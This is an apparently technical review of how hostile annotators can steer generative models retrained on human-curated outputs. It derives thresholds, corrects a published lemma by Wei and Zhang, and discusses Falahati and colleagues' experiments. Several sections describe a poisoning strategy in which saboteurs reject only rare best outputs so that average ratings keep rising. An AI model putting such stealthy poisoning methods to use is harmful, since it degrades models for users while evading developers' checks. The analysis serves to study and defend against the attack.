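$$p_{\text{new}}(x)=p(x)\left[(1-\varphi)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r}]}+\varphi\,\frac{e^{s(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{s}]}\right].$$

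This is the update for stable differences of taste, with two groups. It doesn't depend on the annotators' motives, so saboteurs and a sincere minority with the same $s$ and the same number of picks would have exactly the same effect on the model. The second group counts as hostile only because we judge the outcome by $r$ alone.

### The exact change in one round

To see whether users are better off after a round, multiply the large-pool update by $e^{r(x)}$ and add up over all outputs:

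$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e^{r}]=(1-\varphi)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{2r}]}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r}]}+\varphi\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r}e^{s}]}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{s}]}.$$

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if they tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. The variance is the covariance of a quantity with itself. Substituting both and subtracting the old average leaves

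$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e^{r}]-\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r}]=(1-\varphi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(e^{r})}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r}]}+\varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_p(e^{r},e^{s})}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{s}]}.$$

The first term is the honest annotators' contribution, which is never negative. The second has the sign of the covariance, so hostile annotators help if they tend to favour outputs that users also like. If $s$ is the same for every output, the covariance is zero and the formula reduces to the one for random clicks.

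The division by $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{s}]$ matters because adding 3 to every value of $s$ changes nobody's choices but makes the covariance about twenty times as large. The division cancels this factor.

Wei and Zhang don't use this identity. Instead, their Lemma 3.3 gives bounds that are meant to hold for any pool size:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e^{r}]-\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r}]\;\ge\;\frac{K-1}{K}\left[(1-\varphi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(e^{r})}{e^{r_{\max}}}+\varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_p(e^{r},e^{s})}{e^{s_{\min}}}\right],$$

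$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e^{r}]-\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r}]\;\le\;\frac{K-1}{K}\left[(1-\varphi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(e^{r})}{e^{r_{\min}}}+\varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_p(e^{r},e^{s})}{e^{s_{\max}}}\right].$$

The subscripts mark the highest and lowest rewards among the outputs the model produces. From this lemma Wei and Zhang draw two conclusions:

- If the covariance is positive, the average of $e^r$ rises and converges to its maximum. They call this the model's inherent robustness.
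- If the covariance is negative, nothing guarantees convergence any more, and the average may oscillate or move away from the maximum.

The first conclusion has real problems, but the second is cautious and mostly right. Its oscillation is doubtful, though, if $\varphi$ and $s$ stay fixed. Two fixed groups of annotators are a case of stable taste, so with large pools, retraining keeps increasing the weighted sum of logarithms given earlier. That sum is bounded above here, so the changes from round to round must shrink to zero. Lasting oscillation would need an attacker who keeps changing tactics, or perhaps small pools.

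### Negative covariance isn't failure yet

Write $V$ for $\mathrm{Var}_p(e^{r})/\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r}]$ and $C$ for the size of $\mathrm{Cov}_p(e^{r},e^{s})/\mathbb{E}_p[e^{s}]$. With a negative covariance, the change in a round is $(1-\varphi)V-\varphi C$, so the average of $e^r$ still rises as long as

$$\varphi<\frac{V}{V+C}.$$

Take two outputs whose genuine rewards differ by 1, and hostile annotators with exactly reversed preferences, $s=-r$. The covariance is negative whenever the model produces both outputs. If the better output has share $q$, the critical hostile share for very large pools works out to

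$$\frac{V}{V+C}=\frac{e-q(e-1)}{e+1},$$

which falls in a straight line as $q$ grows. The table gives this value in its last row. The rows for small pools come from the exact choice probabilities.

| Pool size | Better output at 10% | at 50% | at 90% | at nearly 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K=2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $K=4$ | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| very large | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

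Except when annotators choose between only two outputs, the loop tolerates fewer hostile choices as the model gets better. When the better output has almost all the probability, honest annotators choosing from a very large pool multiply the rival's small share by 0.37, while hostile ones multiply it by 2.72. A small share can grow many times over but cannot fall below zero, so it takes several honest picks to cancel one hostile pick. When the better output is the rare one, the same asymmetry helps it.

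With pairs, the two effects always cancel at one half, because a hostile pick with $s=-r$ is the same as a reversed label. Larger pools therefore make a nearly aligned model easier to damage. At Midjourney's pool size of four, the effect is already about half its maximum.

Because the tolerance falls, early progress is also a poor predictor of later progress. With 40% hostile choices and very large pools, the average rises at first but stops rising once the better output has about 72% of the probability.

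Suppose instead that only 20% of choices are hostile. That is below every critical share in the last row, so the better output gains in every round and eventually takes over completely. The covariance is negative throughout, so negative covariance doesn't rule out even full convergence.

A hostile annotator who picks the worse output whenever the pool contains one does more harm than one with exactly reversed preferences, $s=-r$, who still picks the better output 27% of the time when choosing between the two. If hostile annotators always pick the worse output, average reward in very large pools rises only when their share is below 57%, 32% or 6%, for a better output with 10%, 50% or 90% of the probability, respectively. Small pools limit the damage because many of them contain only the better output. When the better output has 90% of the probability, this limit on the hostile share is 18%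 for pools of four and 32% for pairs.

But an attacker who always picks the worst output would be fairly easy to spot. In Wei and Zhang's attack, the attacker tries to make the covariance as negative as possible but is penalized for choices that look too different from genuine ones.

Another problem with using $e^r$ to measure success is that its average, which Wei and Zhang describe as the expected reward users experience, can rise while the average of $r$ falls. Suppose three outputs have rewards 2, 1 and 0 and shares of 10%, 80% and 10%, and 55% of choices follow $s=-r$. After one round with very large pools, the average of $e^r$ rises from 3.01 to 3.06, while the average of $r$ falls from 1 to 0.98. Probability has moved from the middle output to both extremes, and $e^r$ gives the extra good outputs more weight than the extra bad ones. Which average matters more depends on whether users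 would accept more bad outputs in exchange for a few more excellent ones.

### Positive covariance can fail in small pools

For very large pools, the identity confirms that a positive covariance increases the average of $e^r$ in the next round. The lemma is supposed to show the same for small pools, but it fails in that case.

Suppose annotators choose between two outputs at a time, and the model produces three outputs equally often. Output X has $e^r=2.05$ and $e^s=10$, output Y has $e^r=3$ and $e^s=0.1$, and output Z has $e^r=1$ and $e^s=0.3$. Users like Y best, then X, then Z. Hostile annotators strongly prefer X and like Y least.

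The covariance of $e^r$ and $e^s$ is $+0.04$. If 70% of choices are hostile, Lemma 3.3 gives a lower bound of $+0.18$ and an upper bound of $+0.10$ on the change in the average of $e^r$, and no value can satisfy both. The actual change is about $-0.02$.

The covariance and the hostile annotators' real effect can both be built up pair by pair:

| Pair | Hostile picks of the output users prefer | Product of the differences in $e^r$ and $e^s$ | The same, divided by the pair's total $e^s$ |
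|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1% | −9.41 | −0.93 |
| X and Z | 97% | +10.19 | +0.99 |
| Y and Z | 25% | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| Sum | | +0.38 | −0.94 |

The third column's sum divided by nine is the covariance, $+0.04$. The last column's sum divided by nine is the change if every pick were hostile, $-0.10$. The signs differ mainly because of the last pair, Y and Z. This pair contributes little to the covariance because $e^s$ is small for both. But an annotator's choice between them depends only on the ratio of their $e^s$ values, which is one to three, so the annotator picks the output users like least three times out of four.

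This matters less in larger pools, since most of them contain an X and hostile annotators nearly always choose it. For the same three outputs, the average falls if more than 62% of choices are hostile in pairs, or more than 79% in pools of four, and it never falls in very large pools.

The sign of the covariance depends on how decisive the hostile annotators are, as well as on whether the two groups agree about which outputs are good. If we halve every value of $s$, the hostile annotators rank the outputs in the same order but choose less consistently, and the covariance goes from $+0.04$ to $-0.05$.

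There is a version of the condition that works for any pool size. Each group's multiplier averages to 1 over the model's outputs, because probabilities have to add up to 1. The exact change in a round is therefore

$$(1-\varphi)\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(e^{r},H_r)+\varphi\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(e^{r},H_s).$$

The relevant covariance is between $e^r$ and the hostile multiplier, which can't exceed $K$, rather than between $e^r$ and $e^s$, which has no such limit. In the example, $e^s$ is 100 times as large for X as for Y, but with pairs the multiplier is 1.64 for X and 0.51 for Y. For very large pools, the multiplier is proportional to $e^s$ and the two conditions coincide.

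### Where the proof goes wrong

Ferbach and colleagues derived their inequality for honest annotators by writing the gain as a sum over pairs of outputs in the pool. Each pair contributes its squared difference in $e^r$, divided by the pool's total $e^r$. Squares are never negative, so replacing every total with the largest possible one cannot increase the sum, which gives a lower bound on the gain.

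Wei and Zhang follow the same route for the hostile picks, whose contribution is

$$\frac1K\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i<j}\bigl(e^{r(x_i)}-e^{r(x_j)}\bigr)\bigl(e^{s(x_i)}-e^{s(x_j)}\bigr)}{\sum_k e^{s(x_k)}}\right].$$

The numerator now contains products of two different differences, some positive and some negative, as in the table. A larger denominator shrinks the positive terms, but it also shrinks the negative ones, which raises the sum. Wei and Zhang choose the denominator by the sign of the covariance, taking the largest total if it is positive and the smallest if it is negative. Neither choice gives a valid bound, because a sum of terms with mixed signs can change sign when the terms have different denominators.

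The proof then combines the two cases by using the smallest total in both. When the covariance is positive, dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result, so the final lower bound is stronger than the previous step justifies and can exceed the upper bound.

For very large pools, only this second mistake matters, and it is easy to fix. The exact hostile term is the covariance divided by the average of $e^s$, which lies between $e^{s_{\min}}$ and $e^{s_{\max}}$. The printed bounds are therefore correct if the covariance is negative, but $e^{s_{\min}}$ and $e^{s_{\max}}$ need to be swapped if it is positive.

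For small pools, the negative case fails too. With pairs, lowering X's $e^r$ from 2.05 to 2.03 makes the covariance slightly negative. The lower bound then implies that hostile picks alone can reduce the average of $e^r$ by at most 0.007, but they reduce it by 0.11.

The paper appeared in this form at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025, and no correction seems to have followed. Later work from the same group describes the result more carefully. Wei and colleagues say it shows that adversarial curation *can* systematically misalign a model. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, write that noisy or adversarial curation may disrupt alignment. Both statements are true, and neither depends on the covariance condition.

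### A reward that rises toward the wrong output

With very large pools, a positive covariance guarantees improvement in the next round, but even then it doesn't guarantee that the average of $e^r$ converges to its maximum.

Suppose half of all choices are hostile and the model starts with three outputs:

- A, which users like best, has $e^r=1.1$, $e^s=0.01$ and a share of 0.5%.
- B has $e^r=1$, $e^s=1$ and a share of 50%.
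- C has $e^r=0.9$, $e^s=0.95$ and a share of 49.5%.

Hostile annotators agree with users that B is better than C. They only disagree about A, which they almost never pick. Since A is so rare, the agreement about B and C outweighs the disagreement about A, and the covariance is positive, at about 0.0005. It also stays positive in every later round. The large-pool update gives these shares:

| Round | A | B | C | Average of $e^r$ |
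|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 50.0% | 49.5% | 0.951 |
| 1 | 0.29% | 52.1% | 47.7% | 0.953 |
| 10 | 0.002% | 68.8% | 31.2% | 0.969 |
| 60 | almost 0 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.999 |

The average rises in every round and approaches 1, the value for B. With only honest annotators, it would have approached 1.1, because A would have taken over.

In the first round, honest annotators multiply A's share by 1.16 and hostile ones by 0.01. With equal numbers of each, A keeps only 58% of its share. The honest multiplier is too small to offset the hostile one because users like A only slightly more than the alternatives. Even with smaller pools of four, A loses about 46% of its remaining share per round once B dominates.

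The covariance can even turn positive because the best output is disappearing. If A starts at 1% instead of 0.5%, with B and C at 49.5% each, the covariance is negative at first. After one round, A is down to 0.58% and the covariance is positive. The loop now counts as robust by Wei and Zhang's criterion, but only because the model produces less of what people like best.

The example is artificial, but an attack like this seems plausible. A model's best outputs are often rare at first. Saboteurs who choose sensibly among ordinary outputs and reject only the exceptional ones would be hard to tell from normal users, and a developer tracking average ratings would see steady improvement.

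Wei and Zhang lack a counterpart to Ferbach and colleagues' lemma that the probability of the top outputs never shrinks, and the lemma is false in the example. As the model settles on B, the variance of $e^r$ goes to zero, as in the honest loop, but the model no longer produces A, which would raise the average.

The covariance can't fill this gap because it is an average over what the model currently produces, so an output with a share of 0.5% or less barely affects it. It also covers only the current round. To use it for the long run, one would have to know its sign in every future round, which depends on the path the model takes.

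A stronger condition restores full convergence. In every round, and for any threshold, hostile annotators must pick outputs with a genuine reward above the threshold at least as often as a random choice would. The share of top outputs then never falls, whatever the pool size, and hostile picks never lower the average of $e^r$. If the hostile share also stays below some fixed level under 100%, the rest of the original proof holds unchanged. Random pickers meet this condition, and so does anyone whose $s$ increases with $r$, but such annotators are hardly hostile. If annotators reject the best output, its survival depends on whether honest picks raise its share by more than hostile picks reduce it, even while the average of $e^r$ is rising.

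## How large a hostile share the preferred output can withstand

The covariance condition applies only to the next round. An exact long-run condition also exists for very large pools if the hostile share $\varphi$ and the hostile reward $s$ stay fixed, and it doesn't depend on the starting model. Suppose users prefer one of two outputs by a reward of 1, and hostile annotators have exactly the opposite preference. The model then ends up producing only the users' preferred output if at most 27% of choices are hostile. Between 27% and 73% it settles on a mixture, and from 73% upwards the preferred output disappears.

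### The same update in portfolio theory

With two fixed groups of annotators, the weighted sum of logarithms that the large-pool loop climbs is

$$F(p)=(1-\varphi)\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r}]+\varphi\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{s}].$$

Investors face the same problem. Thomas Cover's *An Algorithm for Maximizing Expected Log Investment Return* (1984) shows how to split money among stocks to get the highest average logarithm of return. The algorithm multiplies each holding by the average ratio of that stock's return to the whole portfolio's return. This is exactly the retraining update if stocks are outputs, holdings are their probabilities, and stock $x$ returns $e^{r(x)}$ on a share $1-\varphi$ of trading days and $e^{s(x)}$ on the rest.

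*Variance Reduction Methods for Dirichlet Expectations* (2026) restates the algorithm and its guarantee that if every holding starts above zero, the average log return rises to its maximum. So if there are finitely many outputs and the initial model can produce all of them, the loop raises $F$ to its maximum. The analogy also makes coexistence less surprising. An investor may hold a stock that loses money on most days because it pays well when everything else fails. For the same reason, the loop keeps some of an output that most annotators dislike.

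At the maximum of a concave function, no small shift of probability can increase it. If all the probability is on the genuine optimum A, moving a little of it to another output $x$ changes $F$ in proportion to $x$'s multiplier minus 1. A therefore keeps everything exactly when, for every other output $x$,

$$(1-\varphi)\,e^{r(x)-r(A)}+\varphi\,e^{s(x)-s(A)}\;\le\;1.$$

In other words, no rival could grow from a tiny share once A dominates.

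The condition also ensures that A never loses share before it takes over. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the logarithm of A's multiplier is at least the value of $F$ with everything on A, minus the current value of $F$. That difference can't be negative if putting everything on A maximizes $F$, so the multiplier is at least 1. This result serves the same purpose as the lemma about top outputs that Ferbach and colleagues proved for honest annotators. A still takes over if attackers adapt by changing $\varphi$ and $s$ in every round, as long as the left-hand side stays some fixed margin below 1 for every rival.

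### Two outputs

Let the only rival be B, and write $a=e^{r(A)-r(B)}$ and $b=e^{s(A)-s(B)}$. Users prefer A, so $a$ is above 1, and hostile annotators prefer B, so $b$ is below 1. The condition becomes $(1-\varphi)/a+\varphi/b\le1$, which means

$$\varphi\le\frac{b\,(a-1)}{a-b}\qquad\text{(full convergence)}.$$

B keeps everything if A couldn't grow from a tiny share, that is, if $(1-\varphi)\,a+\varphi\,b\le1$. This gives

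$$\varphi\ge\frac{a-1}{a-b}\qquad\text{(reversal)}.$$

Between the two thresholds, the model settles where both multipliers equal 1, and A's share is

$$\frac{1-\varphi}{1-b}-\frac{\varphi}{a-1}.$$

This share falls linearly from 1 at the first threshold to 0 at the second, so A loses its majority halfway between them. The table gives A's final share for very large pools. In the first two columns, hostile annotators' preferences are the reverse of users' preferences, $s=-r$. In the last column, users prefer A by 1, and hostile annotators never pick A if the pool contains B.

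| Hostile share of choices | $s=-r$, gap 1 | $s=-r$, gap 2 | Never pick A, gap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| 20% | 100% | 89% | 68% |
| 30% | 93% | 76% | 53% |
| 40% | 72% | 63% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 21% |
| 60% | 28% | 37% | 5% |
| 70% | 7% | 24% | 0% |

With reversed preferences, the thresholds simplify to $1/(a+1)$ and $a/(a+1)$. They are 27% and 73% for a reward gap of 1, and 12% and 88% for a gap of 2. So a larger gap makes full convergence easier to prevent but reversal harder to cause.

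The reason is again that a strong preference for a rare output helps it more than an equally strong preference against it hurts it. If A has nearly everything, widening the gap from 1 to 2 raises the hostile annotators' factor for B from 2.7 to 7.4, while the honest annotators' factor only falls from 0.37 to 0.14. If B has nearly everything, A is the rare output, so the larger gap helps the honest annotators.

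When the two groups' preferences vary separately, the strength of the hostile annotators' preference mainly determines whether they can prevent full convergence. The first threshold never exceeds $b$, however strongly users prefer A, so hostile annotators who prefer B by 1 can prevent full convergence with 37% of the choices. Whether A survives depends mainly on how strongly users prefer it. The second threshold never falls below $1-1/a$, however strongly hostile annotators dislike A, so if users prefer A by 1, A survives any attack that makes up less than 63% of choices.

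A small genuine advantage therefore gives little protection. In the earlier example where the average reward rose while the best output vanished, users liked A only slightly more than B. The values of $e^r$ were 1.1 for A and 1 for B, while $e^s$ was 100 times as high for B. The thresholds are therefore 0.1% and 9%. Half of the choices were hostile, which is above both thresholds, so A was bound to vanish from the start, even though the covariance was positive in every round.

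These are limits, and the retraining loop can take many rounds to reach them. With a gap of 1 and reversed preferences, once A dominates, B's share takes 7 rounds to shrink a thousandfold if no choices are hostile, 39 if 20% are, and about 150 if 25% are. A developer who stops after ten rounds could easily mistake slow convergence for coexistence of A and B.

### Compromises and near-misses

With more than two outputs, A has to beat each of the others, and its strongest competitor may be one that neither group rates highest. Suppose users rate A at 0, B at −1 and a third output C at −0.2, while hostile annotators rate them at 0, 1 and 0.8. C is a compromise that each group rates only 0.2 below its favourite.

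If the model could only produce A and B, it would end up producing only A with up to 27% hostile choices, and at 30% A would still make up 93% of its output. With C also available, the model ends up producing only A up to 13%. Above that, it produces a mix of A and C until 29%, and from 29% to 71% it produces only C. So at 30% the users' favourite, A, disappears, although users like C nearly as much.

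An image generator can produce pictures that differ only slightly from the one users like best, and some of those differences will appeal to hostile annotators. If users' reward is smooth, a small enough change from its peak barely lowers it, while the hostile group's gain is proportional to the size of the change. Any hostile share above zero then violates the condition, and the model settles slightly away from the users' optimum. If both rewards fall with the squared distance from each group's favourite point, and these points are close together, 10% hostile choices move the model 10% of the way from the users' point to the hostile group's. For continuous outputs, the amount of reward users lose is therefore a more useful measure than whether convergence is complete.

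### Pool size

For pairs, an output gains share when it beats a random opponent from the current model more than half the time. A beats $x$ with probability

$$(1-\varphi)\,\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(x)}}+\varphi\,\frac{e^{s(A)}}{e^{s(A)}+e^{s(x)}}.$$

If A would get more than half the votes against every rival, its share grows in every round until it has everything, whatever the starting model. If it would get less than half against some rival, that rival can grow from a tiny share, so A can't keep everything. Apart from exact ties, A therefore wins if and only if it is what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, an option that would beat each alternative in a head-to-head vote.

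The model may never settle on one output. Suppose users rate three outputs P, Q and R at 1.6, 0.8 and 0, and a third of choices come from hostile annotators who always pick R over Q, Q over P, and R over P. Then Q beats P 54% of the time, R beats Q 54% of the time, and P beats R 55% of the time. The model cycles from P to Q to R and back to P in ever wider swings, without settling. Lasting oscillation is evidently possible when annotators choose between pairs, although very large pools rule it out between two fixed groups. Each cycle is slow, taking more than a hundred rounds.

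For other pool sizes, suppose A has almost all the probability. Almost every pool that contains a rival $x$ then holds one copy of $x$ and $K-1$ copies of A. The rival can't spread if

$$K\left[\frac{1-\varphi}{1+(K-1)\,a}+\frac{\varphi}{1+(K-1)\,b}\right]\le1,$$

where $a$ and $b$ now compare A with $x$. Setting $K=2$ gives the head-to-head rule, and letting $K$ grow gives the large-pool condition. The same reasoning with A as the rare output gives the share at which it disappears. For two outputs and a genuine reward gap of 1, the results are:

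| Pool size | $s=-r$: A takes all up to | A disappears from | Never pick A: A takes all up to | A disappears from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K=2$ | 50% | 50% | 32% | 32% |
| $K=4$ | 38% | 62% | 16% | 47% |
| $K=16$ | 30% | 70% | 4% | 59% |
| very large | 27% | 73% | 0% | 63% |

The figures for $K=4$ and $K=16$ are local conditions, meaning they determine whether a rare output can spread once another dominates. In general, meeting them doesn't guarantee that the model gets close to A in the first place, but with only two outputs it does. Hostile annotators do best, relative to chance, in pools with a single B among many As, so if A is chosen at least as often as chance in those pools, it is in all the others too. With three or more outputs and a pool of four, A could meet the condition against every rival and the model might still settle on something other than A.

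When annotators choose between pairs, the two outputs cannot coexist, because whichever wins the head-to-head vote displaces the other. Larger pools allow coexistence over a wider range of hostile shares, extending it both downward and upward. With reversed preferences and 45% hostile choices, pairs still lead to full convergence on A, while very large pools leave A with 61%. At 55%, pairs eliminate A and very large pools leave it with 39%. A developer who expects a modest attack would therefore prefer pairs, and one who fears that hostile annotators might outnumber honest ones would prefer large pools.

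Suppose hostile annotators always pick the rival when they see it and users never do. The fraction of pools containing a rare rival is about $K$ times the rival's share of the output, and hostile annotators choose from a fraction $\varphi$ of all pools, so the rival's share grows if $K\varphi$ is above 1. Hostile annotators must therefore make more than $1/K$ of the choices to keep a rare rival from dying out, which is 25% for a grid of four like Midjourney's.

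### Two groups with a legitimate claim

Falahati and colleagues study the same loop with two rewards, neither of which they label hostile. In each comparison, $r_1$ governs the choice with probability $q$ and $r_2$ with probability $1-q$. If $r_1$ is the genuine reward and $r_2$ the hostile one, then $q = 1-\varphi$, and their large-pool update is the same as the one Wei and Zhang derived for attacks.

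Instead of single best outputs, they consider two "basins", each containing every output within $\varepsilon$ of one reward's maximum. They assume that the basins don't overlap, that the initial model gives both some probability, and that everything outside them loses share at a guaranteed rate in every round. They also assume that outputs in one basin score clearly worse on the other reward, by gaps $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. The risk is leakage, which here means that an annotator using one reward sometimes picks from the other basin. They summarise it by

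$$\kappa_1=e^{-(\Delta_1-2\varepsilon)},\qquad \kappa_2=e^{-(\Delta_2-2\varepsilon)}.$$

If the first basin's share converges to a value between 0 and 1, that value lies between $(q-\kappa_1)/(1-\kappa_1)$ and $q/(1-\kappa_2)$. As leakage vanishes, both bounds approach $q$, so each group's share of the output approaches its share of the choices. Neither basin collapses if $q$ is between $\kappa_1$ and $1-\kappa_2$.

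For two single outputs, $\kappa_1$ is $1/a$ and $\kappa_2$ is $b$, so one can compare the bounds with the exact share. The lower bound equals A's share if hostile annotators never pick A. The upper bound equals A's share if honest annotators never pick B. With a gap of 2, reversed preferences and 30% hostile choices, the bounds are 65% and 81%, and A's exact share is 76%. The non-collapse condition guarantees coexistence but is stricter than necessary. For a gap of 1, it covers hostile shares from 37% to 63%, while the true range is 27% to 73%. For a gap of 2, it covers 14% to 86%, while the true range is 12% to 88%.

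The theorem depends heavily on its assumption about everything outside the basins. The compromise C from the earlier example violates it, because C is outside both basins for small $\varepsilon$ and still gains probability. Falahati and colleagues acknowledge such cases and say that such a compromise should count as a further basin, but then one has to know where the compromises are before applying the theorem.

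The researchers' simulation shows a compromise taking over. Each of the two rewards falls with squared distance from its own point in a plane, and the researchers vary the distance between the points. When the points are far apart, the model keeps two clusters. When the distance shrinks to about 2, it switches to a single cluster between them. If annotators use these rewards unscaled, the switch should occur at $\sqrt2\approx1.4$ under the large-pool condition, and the clusters should already be almost fully separate at a distance of 2. That is reasonable agreement for a simulation with pools of 100. However, the researchers made coexistence more likely by fitting a model with exactly two clusters from the tenth round on.

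### The Nash bargaining reading

Falahati and colleagues also interpret the final mixture as a fair deal. In John Nash's theory of bargaining, two parties compare each possible agreement with what they would get without one, and the solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. A weighted version first raises each gain to a power that reflects the party's influence.

Take two fixed distributions, $P_1$ on the first basin and $P_2$ on the second, and mix them with weight $\alpha$ on $P_1$. Each group's utility is its average reward, and its fallback is what it would get if the other group's distribution took everything. The first group's gain is then proportional to $\alpha$ and the second group's to $1-\alpha$, so the weighted product is proportional to

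$$\alpha^{q}(1-\alpha)^{1-q},$$

which is highest at $\alpha=q$. The sizes of the gains drop out completely. A group that cares enormously gets no more than one that barely cares, as long as each prefers its own basin.

For the loop to end at this point, each reward must be constant within each basin and leakage must vanish. The comparison also includes only mixtures of $P_1$ and $P_2$, so it ignores any compromise output that both groups might prefer to a mixture. There is a version that needs none of this. Maximising $F$ is the same as maximising

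$$\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r}]^{\,1-\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_p[e^{s}]^{\,\varphi},$$

which is a weighted Nash product over all distributions, with each group's average of $e$ to its reward as utility and a fallback of zero. With very large pools, the loop always ends at this kind of bargain, even when that means a single output.

### What happens when a real model retrains

In their main test, Falahati and colleagues use the CIFAR-10 set-up of Ferbach and colleagues but run it for 25 rounds. Two rewards each favour one class of image, and the researchers vary how often each reward determines the choice. They measure class entropy, which is 0 if every image belongs to one class, 0.69 for an even split between two classes, and 2.30 for an even split among all ten.

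They don't state the pool size or reward scale for this sweep. Ferbach and colleagues used a scale of 5 and kept 2,500 of 50,000 images per round, which suggests pools of 20 if each image went into one pool. In their smaller experiments on synthetic two-dimensional points, they used pairs and kept half of the samples. The predictions below are long-run values for a scale of 5, assuming the classifier is certain about every image. The table includes $K=3$ because the collapse predicted for that pool size is roughly where the observed one occurs.

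| Smaller group's share of choices | Measured entropy | Predicted, $K=3$ | Predicted, $K=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.26 |

The measured drop between 40% and 30% is much sharper than the formula predicts for any large pool. If the images at 30% fell into only two classes, an entropy of 0.04 would mean that the smaller group's class had shrunk to about 0.6% of the output. With pools of 20, the formula predicts nearly 30%. Changing the reward scale would barely narrow this gap, because both groups already choose so decisively that the one-in-$K$ rule applies. Only a pool of three puts the threshold between 30% and 40%, but a rare class should then lose only about a tenth of its share per round, which is probably too slow to reach 0.6% in 25 rounds.

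Chance losses are unlikely to explain the discrepancy, since a group with 30% of the choices picks about 750 images in every round. Perhaps the retrained generator favours the larger class instead of reproducing the class proportions of its training set, a small bias that would compound over 25 rounds. The measurements are also noisy, with a higher entropy at 20% than at 30%. At 50% and 40%, the entropy is above 0.69, the maximum for two classes, so the model was still producing images that the classifier assigned to other classes. The sweep supports the idea that a lopsided split can eliminate the smaller group's class, but it doesn't confirm the predicted shares. If the discrepancy holds up, it is good news for a platform under attack, because a hostile group with 30% of the choices would have ended up with almost nothing.

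Falahati and colleagues tested pool size separately, from 16 to 1,024, and found that the curves for 256 and above nearly coincide. This supports the large-pool theory for large pools. The test did not cover pools of two to four, the sizes users actually see and where the thresholds change most.

They also increased the number of equally weighted preferences from two to five. Entropy rose from 1.10 to 1.69, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, fell from 77.6 to 35.9. They interpret this as better quality as well as more diversity, but FID compares the output with the whole dataset, so a model that generates five classes scores better than one that generates two, even if the individual images are no better. Ferbach and colleagues attribute most of the FID increase in their own runs to uneven class proportions.

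The experiment closest to current practice used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 30 rounds of 500 answers. One automated scorer rewarded helpfulness and another rewarded safety. Selecting for only one of these qualities made the answers worse on the other. With an even split, the model did reasonably well on both and kept more varied wording. Most people would want both preferences to count in this case, and the two are compatible enough that one answer can satisfy both.

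### A minority or an attacker

*Embrace the Diversity*, an earlier workshop paper by Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, presents the stable mixture as a fair allocation between competing preferences. This is reasonable if one group wants realism and the other creativity, but if the second group works for a competitor, the same mixture means that the attack has permanently succeeded.

The model updates in the same way whether the people choosing an output sincerely prefer it or are saboteurs. In the earlier example of stable taste, 10% of people strongly preferred output B, and the model settled on producing B 14% of the time. If B is a style of watercolour, a minority gets pictures it loves, but if B is a subtly broken picture that saboteurs keep choosing, about one picture in seven is broken. Falahati and colleagues prove that the variance of each reward stays positive, and they count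 this as preserved diversity. During an attack, the same variance means that users keep getting some outputs they like less.

No pool size removes attackers while protecting sincere minorities of the same size with equally strong preferences. Comparing pictures in pairs eliminates the preferences of any group that loses the head-to-head vote, including a sincere minority with unusual taste. Very large pools give some influence to a small group with strong preferences, even if its members are saboteurs. *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models* (Falahati, 2026) describes alignment as a mechanism design problem, in which the way preferences are combined determines whether a model collapses, compromises or remains pluralistic. On that view, choosing the number of pictures in a grid is partly a decision about whose preferences count.

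The bargaining interpretation has a similar problem because it weights each group by its share of choices, which anyone on an open platform can increase by clicking more often. It also assumes that, without a bargain, users would get a model that produces only what the other group wants. That may be right for two communities that have to share a model. But if the developer is entitled to exclude the saboteurs, users would get a model that produces only their favourite output without a bargain, so they have nothing to gain from one.

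A developer needs information beyond the picks to tell the groups apart. People who sincerely prefer watercolours will probably download them, share them and ask for more. Someone who picks broken pictures to damage a competitor has no use for them afterwards, although a careful attacker could imitate sincere users.

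## What mixing in trusted data does and does not protect

A developer who can't tell saboteurs from a sincere minority can still limit how far either group moves the model, by adding reference data to the training set in every round. If reference data make up a share $\alpha$ of that set, the update is

$$p_{\text{new}}(x)=\alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p(x)\,H(x),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of the reference data and $H$ is the multiplier for whatever mix of annotators is choosing. The first term pulls the model back towards the reference data, whether the annotators have made it better or worse. So the same data that keep bad outputs from taking over also hold back the outputs people like best.

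### Near-ties without reference data

Without reference data, a tiny difference in reward can decide which output the model ends up producing after repeated retraining. Suppose honest annotators give output A a reward of 1 and output B a reward of 0.99. The model ends up producing only A. If A's reward falls by 0.01 and B's rises by 0.01, the model ends up producing only B.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this for pools of any size. They change each output's reward by at most $\eta$ and compare the two final models by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. If the initial model can produce outputs whose reward falls short of the maximum by at most $\eta$, some such change moves the final model by a distance of 1, the largest possible. The proof raises the rewards of these near-best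 outputs to the old maximum and lowers the rewards of the previous best outputs by $\eta$, so the old and new final models have no output in common.

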